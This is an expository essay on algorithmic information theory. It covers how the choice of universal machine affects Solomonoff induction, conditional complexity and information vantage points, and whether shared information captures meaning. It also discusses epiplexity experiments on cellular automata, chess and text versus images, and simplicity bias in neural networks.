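Any universal machine can be modified so that it prints *Hamlet* if the first bit of a program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, but *Hamlet* now has a one-bit program and a probability of at least one half. The programs for everything else are only one bit longer than before. We could do the same for a particular record of coin flips, so this kind of simplicity has nothing to do with meaning.

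Another change makes almost everything look like noise. Suppose a program that starts with 0 copies its remaining bits to the output, and an ordinary program runs only if a 1 and ten million 0s come before it. This machine is still universal, but the shortest program for any string of up to ten million bits is a 0 followed by the string. A book, a planetary record and a series of coin flips, each four million bits long, then have almost exactly the same probability.

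Both machines obey the invariance theorem, because its bound can be very large. The padded machine never adds more than about ten million bits to a program, so a planetary record becomes compressible again when it grows much longer than that. Sterkenburg notes that for any two fixed machines, the complexity per symbol converges as a sequence gets longer. However, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a proof that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the strings of any fixed length.

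However, an interpreter for a special machine, written for an ordinary computer, must be at least as long as the number of bits the special machine saves. If the shortest program for *Hamlet* is 500,000 bits on the ordinary computer and one bit on a machine with the play built in, the interpreter must take at least 499,999 bits. Otherwise, the interpreter and the one-bit program would together form a program for *Hamlet* shorter than 500,000 bits.

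The same reasoning shows how different two machines must be to reverse which program is shorter, the book's or the orbit's. If the earlier estimates are right, the orbit's program is about 1.59 million bits shorter. Changing machines can reverse the order only if the interpreters between them, one in each direction, total at least that many bits. With interpreters of 100,000 bits each, the orbit's program would still be shorter by almost 1.4 million bits. The order would therefore be the same in ordinary programming languages, but might differ on a machine with a large built-in library.

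It is hard to say which machines are natural. A forum post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asks whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. One commenter observed that every language has a bias: English makes minds and intentions easy to describe, Turing machines suit systems that change in discrete steps, and another language might suit continuous mathematics. The commenter suggested measuring the distance between languages by the length of their interpreters, then moving the starting point towards languages in which successful physical theories are short. Someone else replied that requiring one program to output the known theories along with the new one has a similar effect. A new theory that shares much with the old ones then adds few bits.

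### Whether more data removes the difference

Defenders of the theory often answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. The probabilities under two universal priors differ by at most a bounded factor. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 therefore implies that the two priors, once rescaled to sum to one, end up making the same predictions with probability one according to the priors themselves. However, Sterkenburg points out that there are always some sequences on which two universal predictors never agree.

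Another objection to universal priors is that nobody can compute them. Defenders reply that we can compute approximations. The philosopher Neth argued in 2023 that this reply conflicts with the defence that priors based on different machines agree in the long run. Every computable approximation fails to learn some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument, and two approximations can fail on different ones. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives an endless string of 0s a probability of zero, while another might give it a probability of one. If the data are all 0s, the two will disagree for ever. These predictors are crude, but more careful approximations aren't guaranteed to agree in the long run either.

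Convergence guarantees that the choice of machine will stop mattering, but only for a prior that nobody can use. Defenders of universal priors lose that guarantee if they rely on approximations.

It is unclear how a physical reasoner could hold beliefs that no physical process can calculate. This is a problem for anyone who defends the uncomputable prior as a representation of our real beliefs and treats an approximation as only a tool for calculating them. Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more modest defence, based on a computable procedure that runs all programs side by side and gives each n-bit beginning of a program a share 2^−n of the running time. It does nearly as well as any predictor that is both short and fast, although the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of that predictor's program. It fails on some computable sequences but keeps a useful part of the guarantee.

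Even the guarantee of convergence doesn't help much for a single book, because the book is only four million bits long and the padded machine doesn't start to behave like an ordinary one until after more than ten million.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg traces the reliability of universal priors to dominance, not to a preference for short programs. A mixture dominates each model in it because, whatever positive weights it uses, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the model gives it. Even if the law of planetary motion had a weight of 2^−10,000,000 and most of the rest went to needlessly elaborate models, the prior's predictions would still eventually converge to those of the law.

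But it would learn much more slowly. Its regret against a predictor that knew the law could reach ten million bits instead of about 5,000. Sterkenburg is right that dominance alone guarantees eventual success, but the weights determine how much data the prior needs, and for any record of realistic length that matters more than success in the limit.

A defender might add that no prior can favour long programs indefinitely. The weights add up to at most one, so at most 1,024 programs can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, and every program beyond some length must have less. But that length has no upper limit and may exceed the length of any book.

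Solomonoff described his theory as a "gold standard" for prediction, an ideal that practical methods could approach. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation to a universal prior if we choose a suitable machine and stop the calculation at a suitable point. He raises the same doubt about claims that neural networks approximate the prior. He thinks that advising researchers to approach the ideal amounts to little more than telling them to include as many hypotheses as they can.

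We might hope to choose the machine by experience, keeping the one whose preferences have worked best. Ebtekar and colleagues use an example to explain why this can't be the whole justification. An unknown function takes the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as inputs and gives numbers in the same range as outputs. We have seen that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to know what it does to 0. The rule "leave the number unchanged" predicts 0. The rule

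x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

fits the same three observations and predicts 9. For each of the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion functions fit the data and give that answer. Records of earlier problems don't help unless we assume something about how they resemble the new one, and learning which assumption to make is another problem of the same form.

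### *Hamlet* for four readers

Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring methods that are accessible to us. A method may be accessible because it is simple, or because someone has already written it and we know where to find it. A method with next year's sports results built in is not accessible, however well it would predict them.

They measure the accessibility of a text by the length of the shortest message from which a particular reader could recover it, using *Hamlet* as their example. The table adds rough lengths at eight bits per character, assuming that the play is 180,000 characters long and that gzip compresses it as well as it did *Alice*.

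| Message | Length, in bits | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1,440,000 | Nothing beyond the character code |
| The text compressed with gzip | about 510,000 | The decompression program |
| A download command of 28 characters | 224 | A computer with internet access |
| The words "Text of Hamlet" | 112 | A memory of the play, or a copy to look up |

Each message is in effect a program that outputs the play. The shorter ones work because the reader already has the information they leave out, or can look it up.

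Conditional complexity makes the dependence on background knowledge exact. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as a separate input. If y is a library of a million books that includes x, then K(x | y) is about 20 bits, which is enough to number the books, plus a short instruction. If y is a record of unrelated coin flips, K(x | y) is almost certainly about the same as K(x).

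The algorithmic mutual information of two strings, K(x) − K(x | y), is the number of bits that having one saves in describing the other. For *Alice*, already having Nacrith's language model reduces the best total from 92,992 bytes to 17,458. Both figures are upper bounds, so their difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model and the book share a lot of information.

Background knowledge can even reverse whether a book or an orbit takes more bits to specify. A reader with a mechanics textbook might need only 300 bits to specify one particular orbit, but a reader who owns *Hamlet* needs only 112 to specify the play. For a new novel, a reader with a model of English saves the 300,000 bits that describe the model, but still needs the 1.3 million that pick out the novel, except for any that follow from something else the reader knows.

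A reader with unlimited computing time could work out some background knowledge without being given it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that someone in 1960 could in principle have derived much of today's software from mathematics and the data then available. That person could not have derived later astronomical measurements, or unpredictable changes in art, culture and politics. Many of the details that make a novel long to describe can't be derived either.

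### Prediction from an information vantage point

An information vantage point is everything that a predictor can consult when it begins. Ebtekar and colleagues represent it as a fixed universal machine and a string q that the machine can read, such as a snapshot of a computer's files and the World Wide Web. Their version of the universal prior runs random programs on this machine. The program that downloads *Hamlet* is then short, as are programs that use existing languages or fetch existing predictors. Someone who prefers a different programming language can store its interpreter in q, and programs in that language then need only enough extra bits to locate the interpreter.

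Let L(x | q) be the code length of x under this prior. For a rival predictor with program p, the mutual information of p and x relative to q is

I(p : x | q) = L(x | q) − L(x | p, q).

This is the number of bits that p would save someone who already had q. The main result, Theorem 3, is that for every string x,

L(x | q) − (the rival's code length for x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c,

where c depends only on the fixed machine. The proof has three steps:

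- A universal machine that can read p can imitate the rival. L(x | p) is therefore at most the rival's code length plus a constant.
- The regret is then at most L(x | q) − L(x | p) plus a constant.
- Reading q as well as p can't add more than a constant, because a program can ignore q. So L(x | p) is at least L(x | p, q) minus a constant, and putting this into the previous step gives the theorem.

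Suppose *Hamlet* takes 500,000 bits to encode under q, which doesn't contain the play. A rival predictor with a copy can predict every letter, so q's regret is 500,000 bits, all of which were already in the rival's program. If the rival had a copy of *Macbeth* instead, it could use Shakespeare's vocabulary and style to predict *Hamlet*, but its advantage over q could be no greater than the information the two plays share beyond what q already contains.

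The older bound on regret counted the whole length of the rival's program, including bits unrelated to the data, which Theorem 3 leaves out. For example, a rival with a billion random digits in its program has a very long description, but those digits almost certainly contain no information about *Hamlet*.

Theorem 5 also limits how anyone could produce a better rival. If a program of r bits generates p from q and random numbers, the expected value of I(p : x | q) is at most r plus a constant. A lucky guess can exceed this bound, but the chance of exceeding it by k bits falls in proportion to 2^−k. An engineer can give a predictor information she has, but can't create information about data that she hasn't seen and the predictor hasn't been given.

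Theorem 3 assumes nothing about where x comes from. To conclude that no realistic method can do much better, Ebtekar and colleagues need further assumptions. The process that designs the rival predictor must be computable, which they support with the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that computers can simulate all physical processes. The information used in the design must also be available from the vantage point. If the engineer has read a letter that isn't in q, she can build its contents into a predictor. The prior also has unlimited time and memory, which no real predictor has.

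The theorem also applies only when success is measured by code length. If a predictor must name the next bit and we count its mistakes, an adversary can construct a sequence on which it is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time, even though both have very short programs and so contain almost no information about the data.

A reader's earlier books can enter the calculation either as part of q or as data that the prior has already predicted. After predicting a long run of 0s, a universal prior gives the next bit a probability of nearly 1 of being 0. If the run is in q instead, the prior always gives a 1 at least some minimum probability, however long the run is. Similarly, after predicting a thousand English books in a row, the prior might assign a probability of nearly 1 to the next book being in English, whereas with those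 books in q it would give a French book a higher probability. Putting the earlier books in q bounds the regret on each new book separately, but these bounds add up over a large library.

This approach gives a reason for preferring some machines to others, but it gives up the idea that a text has one true complexity. A machine with *Hamlet* built in suits only someone who has the play. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and regard data as random to the extent that computations accessible from the vantage point can't predict them. By that standard, a new novel contains more noise for a child than for a literary historian. The theorem guarantees that no method accessible to either reader would predict the novel much better than they do, but not that either will predict it well.

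### Meaning as shared information

Mutual information might also offer a way to define meaning. A text could be meaningful to the extent that it shares information with the world it describes or with its readers. Two examples with invented numbers test this idea.

Suppose that a set of clay tablets in an undeciphered script records deliveries to a palace in 10,000 signs. A dictionary and grammar of the language take 100,000 bits, and a reader who had them could save one bit per sign in describing the tablets by also knowing what was delivered. Without them, even a complete list of the deliveries wouldn't shorten the description much, because spelling out the dictionary and grammar takes far more bits than the list then saves. The mutual information of the tablets and the deliveries is therefore close to zero, but it is 10,000 bits relative to the dictionary and grammar.

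So whether the tablets share information with the deliveries depends on what background knowledge we take as given. The scribes could read the tablets and we can't, though the signs and the deliveries are the same. More text would help, since after about 100,000 signs the full dictionary would save as many bits as it takes to specify. A small part of it, such as the signs for numbers, might reach that point much sooner if the entries on each tablet add up to a total at the bottom. The key to a substitution cipher takes only 93 bits to specify, and for someone who knows English, decoding saves about 3.45 bits per letter compared with treating the text as random typing, so 27 letters are enough.

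Two fluent reports on the harvest at a thousand farms each give a six-digit figure for every farm. One author copied the figures from the official register, and the other made them up at random. Without the register, the figures in either report take about 20,000 bits to specify, and nothing in the style distinguishes the reports. Given the register, the true figures take almost no bits, while the invented ones still take about 20,000. By Theorem 5, a short procedure with no access to the register would have practically no chance of producing the true report.

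Mutual information detects something that complexity and sophistication miss, but it doesn't measure whether a text is true. If the dishonest author had added 7 to every figure in the register, the false report would share almost as much information with the register as the true one, because a reader who knew the trick could recover every correct figure.

Shared information also differs from meaning. The report with made-up figures shares no information with the harvest beyond the names of the farms, but a reader understands what it claims, which is why we can call it false. Readers can likewise understand a novel about a murder that never happened. A record of coin flips shares every bit with the flips, although most people would find it less meaningful than *Hamlet*. Counting the information a text shares with its readers doesn't solve the problem, because someone who has memorised a random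 password shares all of its information too.

The missing element is an interpretation, a rule that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. The dictionary in the tablet example supplies part of this rule. A program could contain such a rule and apply it to true and false sentences alike, so the theory can measure the rule's length. But mutual information with the facts alone doesn't identify the right rule, because the dishonest report is true under a rule that subtracts 7 from every figure.

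### Whether programs can refer to anything

A more basic objection, from a critic in an online discussion, is that Solomonoff induction deals in programs, which contain instructions for handling symbols, not claims about electrons or planets. The equations F = ma and P = IV have the same form, but one relates force, mass and acceleration and the other relates power, current and voltage. Students learn the difference from their teachers, not from the algebra. Renaming a program's "mass" variable to gibberish wouldn't change what the program does. On this view, a program describes the world only when people interpret it.

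One reply is that a program can be connected to the world through where its inputs come from and what its outputs affect. Suppose the same multiplication code runs in two devices, one attached to a scale and an accelerometer, the other to an ammeter and a voltmeter. In the first, a stored number rises and falls with the mass on the scale, and the device uses that number to predict the force. Renaming the variable doesn't change this connection. A vantage point includes such connections, since it specifies which instruments and records a predictor can consult.

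This reply answers the claim that symbols in a program can never be connected to anything, but it doesn't show that the prior will settle on a correct description of the world. Many programs with different internal workings make the same predictions, such as an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred model with equally accurate orbits, and the prior gives weight to all of them. It may favour the shorter ones, but the observations can't show which program's internal workings are correct.

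Error is harder to explain. If the scale sticks, the stored number no longer matches the mass, and we want to say that the device recorded the mass incorrectly, not that the number now represents the position of a stuck needle. The number's correlation with the needle fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires something besides the present correlation, such as what the designer built the device to measure or how it behaves when it works properly. The made-up harvest figures raise the same difficulty. The usual answer there is that a community of speakers settles what the words mean before any particular author uses them to deceive.

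## What changes when computation is limited

A universal prior weights programs by length and ignores how long they take to run. In a deterministic world, it would give more weight to a 261,000-bit program that simulates the whole universe to find one book than to a 1.6-million-bit program that prints the book in a second. No real reader or computer could run the simulation. Data that a short program can produce may therefore look like noise to anyone with limited time.

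### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. It builds on a procedure, adapted from Levin's search method, that runs all programs side by side. This procedure generates each computable universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would on its own, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber postulated that all the outputs the procedure can't compute within t steps should have a total probability of 1/t. For example, outputs that take more than a trillion steps share a trillionth of the probability.

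The best predictions under this prior minimise Levin complexity, which is the length of a program in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time therefore raises the complexity as much as adding one bit to the program.

This penalty can be small even for a simulation of physics. Suppose the simulation divides space into cells one Planck length across and updates each cell once per Planck time. With the earlier figures for the size and age of the observable universe, it makes about 10^246 updates, which adds about 817 bits. For a language program, a trillion steps would add 40 bits. The physics program's total rises from 261,000 bits to about 262,000, still far below 1.6 million.

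The time penalty is much larger if the program has to compute Everett's whole wavefunction. On an ordinary computer, each additional two-state particle doubles the number of values to track, so n particles add about n bits to the penalty. About 1.4 million particles, far fewer than a speck of dust contains, would add more bits than the physics program saves. A single history with pseudorandom noise takes much less time to compute. Schmidhuber therefore predicts that apparently random events such as beta decay follow patterns from a short, fast generator.

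A strict time limit has a greater effect than a logarithmic penalty on running time because it excludes slow programs. The largest limit that Finzi and colleagues consider is 10^25 arithmetic operations. The simulation would need about 10^221 times as many, while a language model fits within the limit.

### A book in cipher

A patient reader can solve a simple substitution cipher from letter frequencies, without trying all 27! keys. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a good modern cipher. Yet enciphering the million-character book with a modern cipher and a 256-bit key, as with the substitution cipher, adds only the key and a short piece of code to the book's program, so the universal prior treats the book and its enciphered version almost alike.

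A reader with unlimited computation could also find the key by trying all 2^256 possibilities and keeping the one that produces English. About 75 letters are enough to identify the right key, compared with 27 for the substitution cipher. But a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. In practice, a reader without the key can do no better than treat the enciphered book as random typing.

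This reader's difficulty is the time it takes to find the key, which a time limit on programs doesn't capture. A program that already contains the key can reproduce the enciphered book in a fraction of a second, so it passes any reasonable limit, and its Levin complexity is also low. One way to represent the difficulty is to draw the key at random after the reader has chosen a program. The program then can't have the right key built in and has to work for whichever key is drawn.

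### Two parts within a time limit

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", uses this approach. Finzi and colleagues define it for data drawn from a probability distribution, not for a single string. An acceptable model is a program P that can do two things within a time limit T: calculate the probability of any given string, and generate samples with those probabilities. Let P* be the acceptable program that minimises

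|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where X is the random data and |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy of X is the second term for P*, the average number of bits that the data still need once the reader has the model.

For example, suppose the modest model of English described earlier takes 300,000 bits and the richer one takes 3 million. The richer model gives a shorter total only when the dataset is larger than about four books. The epiplexity of a single book is therefore 300,000 bits, and that of a thousand books is 3 million. Larger datasets typically have more epiplexity because describing finer regularities in them saves more bits than the description takes.

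Using a distribution also avoids the earlier problem with sophistication, where a short program that runs other programs up to a time limit could serve as the model of a book. Sophistication with a time limit would have this problem for every string.

### Pseudorandom data

A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can reliably tell from coin flips. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Let ε be the largest difference that any fast test can find between its rate of accepting the generator's output and its rate of accepting coin flips. For an output of n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

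n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. For a good generator, nε is negligible. The proof turns any model of the output into a test:

- Suppose a fast model P compresses the output. For each t, we can test whether P encodes a string in at most n − t bits.
- At most one string in 2^t can pass this test, because P's probabilities sum to one. Coin flips therefore pass with a probability of at most 2^−t, and the generator's output passes at most ε more often.
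- Adding these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average. The time-bounded entropy is therefore almost n.
- A short program that treats the data as coin flips already achieves a total of n + c bits, so almost nothing is left over for the length of a better model.

A pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed might produce four million bits. The Shannon entropy of this output is only 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code, even with a time limit on the program. Yet its time-bounded entropy is about four million bits, by a theorem that assumes pseudorandom generators exist. Cryptographers widely make this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The same argument applies to a good cipher with a random key.

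### Measuring structure from training runs

Searching all programs that run within a time limit is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They estimate how many bits it takes to describe the training process that produced a network's weights, because counting the bits in the weights themselves would greatly overstate what a large network had learned from a little data.

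Prequential coding gives a quick estimate. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it. They repeat this with each new piece, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the bits that the same data would need under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

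the sum over all training steps of (loss at that step − loss of the final network on the same data).

Loss is the number of bits it takes to encode each piece with the network, so the estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per character to 2 over a million characters, it averages 1 bit per character above its final value, and the estimate is a million bits. The loss never falls on coin flips and falls almost at once on a simple pattern, so both estimates are small.

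This method isn't rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give an upper bound. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could run within the time limit. Requential coding, which *Requential Coding* (2026) describes in detail, avoids both problems. A teacher network learns from the real data, and a student network learns from samples that the teacher generates. Any typical sample will do, so the sender can use randomness shared with the receiver and send only enough bits to correct the student's probabilities to the teacher's. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 3/4 and the student gives it 1/2, this takes about 0.19 bits per toss on average, plus a small overhead, whereas encoding the toss itself with the student's probabilities would take a full bit. Adding the lengths of these corrections over the whole training run gives the length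 of an explicit description of the student.

*Requential Coding* reports that calculating this length takes about 2.33 times as many operations as ordinary training and twice the memory. Finzi and colleagues report that, in practice, the method is usually two to ten times slower than prequential coding. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order. With either method, the researchers train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and choose the one with the shortest two-part description for a given budget.

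### Three equally short laws

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule. The main experiment used three of the 256 possible rules:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
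- Under rule 30, each cell takes its left neighbour's value, but flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- Under rule 54, each cell keeps its own value, but flips it if either neighbour is 1.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The test data contained 100 million output cells, or about 1.6 million rows. Rule 15 was easy because after 48 steps the flips cancel out and the row has only moved 48 places. The loss fell quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was close to its maximum and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity, although the rule is no longer than the other two.

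These results depend on the networks as well as on the time limit. An ordinary program can apply any of the rules 48 times to a row of 64 cells with 3,072 updates. The whole dataset takes about 5 billion updates, far less computation than training the networks. If any program within the same time limit were allowed, the shortest model for each of the three datasets would therefore be its rule, and neither rule 30 nor rule 54 would have much entropy or epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using a single architecture can distort their estimates. They expect the effect to be small in most cases, but it is large here. They also mention that the definition could be restricted to models that a particular training method can reach, and the experiment fits that version better.

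In a further experiment, some networks had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others could work in stages, predicting 16 rows in turn, each four steps after the last. With small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total, and its epiplexity rose with the budget. These networks probably learned about recurring patterns called gliders, which move along the row and collide in predictable ways. Above a certain budget, predicting in stages gave the shorter total and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and did not need to learn the patterns.

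Finzi and colleagues call this kind of structure emergent. In their definition, observers with more and less computing time find about the same amount of structure in a single step of a process, but over many steps the observer with less time needs a longer model, and the difference in length grows with the number of steps. They suggest Conway's Game of Life as a likely example but haven't proved it. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget. A program that simulates physics might eventually replace a long model of language, but running it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

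### Predicting a murder mystery

A predictor may need more structure than the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. When the detective in a novel is about to name the murderer, a reader can predict the name only by working out from the clues who did it. The novelist may never have solved that problem, because she could choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit.

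They reproduced this difference with rule 30. They ran the rule for four steps on a row of 32 cells, then hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Producing this data requires only running the rule and deleting some cells, but to predict the final row, the network has to infer the missing cells from the part of that row it has already seen. With h cells hidden, the loss fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network learned to try all 2^h possibilities. The measured epiplexity also rose as they hid more cells.

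In an easier version, a random table listed the probabilities of the next symbol after each of eight symbols. The network received the table with some symbols' probabilities missing, followed by 512 symbols generated from the full table. It learned to use the table where it could and to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, although the program that generated the data contained no estimation method. Epiplexity was higher when the network received part of the table than when it received all or none of it, because a partial table required both methods.

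With unlimited time, a short program could predict such data by running the generator with every possible hidden value and comparing the results. Finzi and colleagues think that when time is limited, there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the generator, but they haven't proved this. The difference in length may be smaller for a real murder mystery than for their artificial data, because an author who wants to be fair to readers has to check that the clues lead to the murderer, and so does some of the reasoning needed to solve the mystery.

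### The order of moves in chess

By Shannon's definition, a chess game's moves and final position contain the same total information in either order. The order matters for a predictor with limited computation, because one that sees the moves first can find the final position by following the rules, while one that sees only the position has to infer how it arose.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters of chess games from Lichess, once with the moves first and once with the final position first. With larger compute budgets, putting the final position first increased both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity. The difference disappeared at small budgets, probably because the networks had learned only superficial patterns that the two formats share.

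To test whether this extra structure was useful elsewhere, they trained 10-million-parameter networks from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two groups had about the same accuracy on difficult chess puzzles. The position-first networks were significantly better at the second task, sorting positions into nine categories by which side was ahead and by how much. This supports a link between epiplexity and transfer, a network's ability to apply what it has learned to a different task. But the second task also gives a position before asking for an answer, much like the position-first training format, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the format.

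### Text compared with images

Finzi and colleagues applied requential coding to web text, chess games and small greyscale images, and found the most epiplexity in text and the least in images. Each dataset contained 5 billion tokens (characters for text and chess, pixels for images), and the budget was 6 × 10^18 operations. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in every dataset. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

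They also made estimates for a trillion tokens from scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs that relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. With a very large computing budget, the prequential estimate of epiplexity approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens and the constants D₀ and β depend on the type of data. For text, D₀ is 1.49 billion and β is 0.285. Putting their constants into this formula and the matching one for entropy, and converting to bits, gives the following figures.

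| A trillion tokens of | Epiplexity, in billions of bits | Time-bounded entropy, in billions of bits | Epiplexity as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 | 0.15% |
| Images of 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 | 0.3% |
| Video in learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 | 0.45% |

Text has about 18 times as much epiplexity as the pixel images, even though it has less entropy. Ten times as much text would have about 5.2 times as much epiplexity, which is similar to how the facts grow in Dębowski's model. The comparison with images depends on how we divide the data into tokens. A text token usually covers several characters, while a pixel token covers only one value. Replacing pixels with learned codes, which stand for small patches of an image, nearly triples the estimate for images, though text stays well ahead in all of these versions.

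Training on text has helped networks with tasks as different as controlling robots and proving theorems, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why. Comparing a handful of data types can't establish this, since text differs from images in many other ways. They also examined an earlier experiment in which a selection method favoured the parts of a training collection on which the loss was falling fastest. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a higher estimated epiplexity and performed better on other tasks and texts than one trained by ordinary sampling. The higher epiplexity isn't surprising, since the prequential estimate measures how much the loss falls. The better performance is more informative, but it comes from a single comparison.

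### How the order can reverse

The table below combines the theorem about pseudorandom data with the earlier guesses about orbits and English. Each row describes a typical example of its kind, and the limited reader doesn't know the seed or key.

| A million characters of | Total for an unlimited reader, in bits | Structure for a limited reader, in bits | Randomness for a limited reader, in bits |
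|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal orbit | 5,300 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Pseudorandom output | a few thousand | almost none | 4.75 million |
| English prose | 1.6 million | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| English prose in a strong cipher | slightly over 1.6 million | almost none | 4.75 million |
| Random typing | 4.75 million | almost none | 4.75 million |

An unlimited reader needs hundreds of times as many bits for the prose as for the pseudorandom output. A limited reader finds the prose partly predictable but can't distinguish the pseudorandom output from random typing, so it needs fewer bits for the prose. The orbit remains simple for both readers because its law is quick to apply. The output of a short law therefore looks like noise only if the reader can't run the law in time, or lacks its starting values and can't work them out.

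A chaotic physical system can have some order that an observer with limited computation can detect and some that it can't. The Lorenz equations, a classic example of chaos, have solutions that trace a butterfly shape. Small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each "Lyapunov time", and so by about 10^13 in thirty. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state after thirty Lyapunov times. Giving the model the starting state made almost no difference to its loss, so the exact final state was random to it, but its predictions still reproduced the butterfly shape reasonably well.

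Background knowledge can change the result as much as extra time. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers simulated financial crises, in which a learner might have to discover how falling prices force investors to sell, pushing prices down further. If the learner also has the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can drop sharply, because the code already describes these mechanisms. The code of a pseudorandom generator wouldn't help in the same way unless the learner also had the seed.

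### Limits of the measure

Nobody has proved that English, or any other natural data, has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, some distributions have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The logarithm of four million is about 22, far below the 300,000 bits guessed for English. They also don't identify a particular distribution with this property. The practical estimates may change when someone finds a better network or training method.

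*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static measure of how much structure is available, regardless of how anyone learns it. The definition limits the best model's running time but not the time needed to find that model. If a library were enciphered with one fixed key, the best model could therefore contain the key. The library would then have slightly more epiplexity than the same books in plain English, even though no reader could discover the key. Estimates from training runs avoid this problem because they count the training time, and the networks would find only noise in the enciphered text.

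*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating epiplexity gives a quickly computed score for each batch of data that a network could learn to increase directly during training. Researchers can use the estimates to compare datasets, but can't easily make epiplexity the goal of training.

Like sophistication, epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not what the structure is about. Patterns generated by rule 54 can have high epiplexity without referring to anything.

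## Whether neural networks share the prior's preference for simplicity

The estimates of epiplexity came from neural networks, and the experiment with rule 30 showed how much those estimates depend on what a network can learn. A network's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the same data. If this bias resembles a universal prior, the results about books and orbits may also help explain how networks learn.

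### What random weights compute

Large networks often predict well even though they usually have far more weights than training examples. Statisticians long expected such models to fit the noise in their data and predict badly. One proposed explanation for the networks' success is that most settings of their weights compute simple functions.

A very small network shows how this could happen. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. We draw w and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. When x is 0, the output depends only on the sign of b. Changing x to 1 changes the output only if w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time. Before any training, the two constant functions therefore have a probability of 3/8 each, and the two functions that depend on x have a probability of 1/8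 each.

In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found a similar preference in much larger networks. It hardly depended on how they drew the weights, and without a way to change it, they could not show that it was why the networks predicted well. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change it. *Nature Communications* published a version of the work in 2025.

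They studied Boolean functions with seven inputs, each either 0 or 1. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so a list of 128 output bits specifies a function, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They then measured each function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(f) is this complexity, the probability of a function f follows an approximate upper limit:

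P(f) ≲ 2^(−aC(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. A complex function is therefore always improbable, but a simple function is not guaranteed to be probable.

### How strong the bias has to be

Each complex function is improbable, but there are many more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity C grows roughly as 2^C. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−C, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8C), the total grows as 2^(0.2C), so functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

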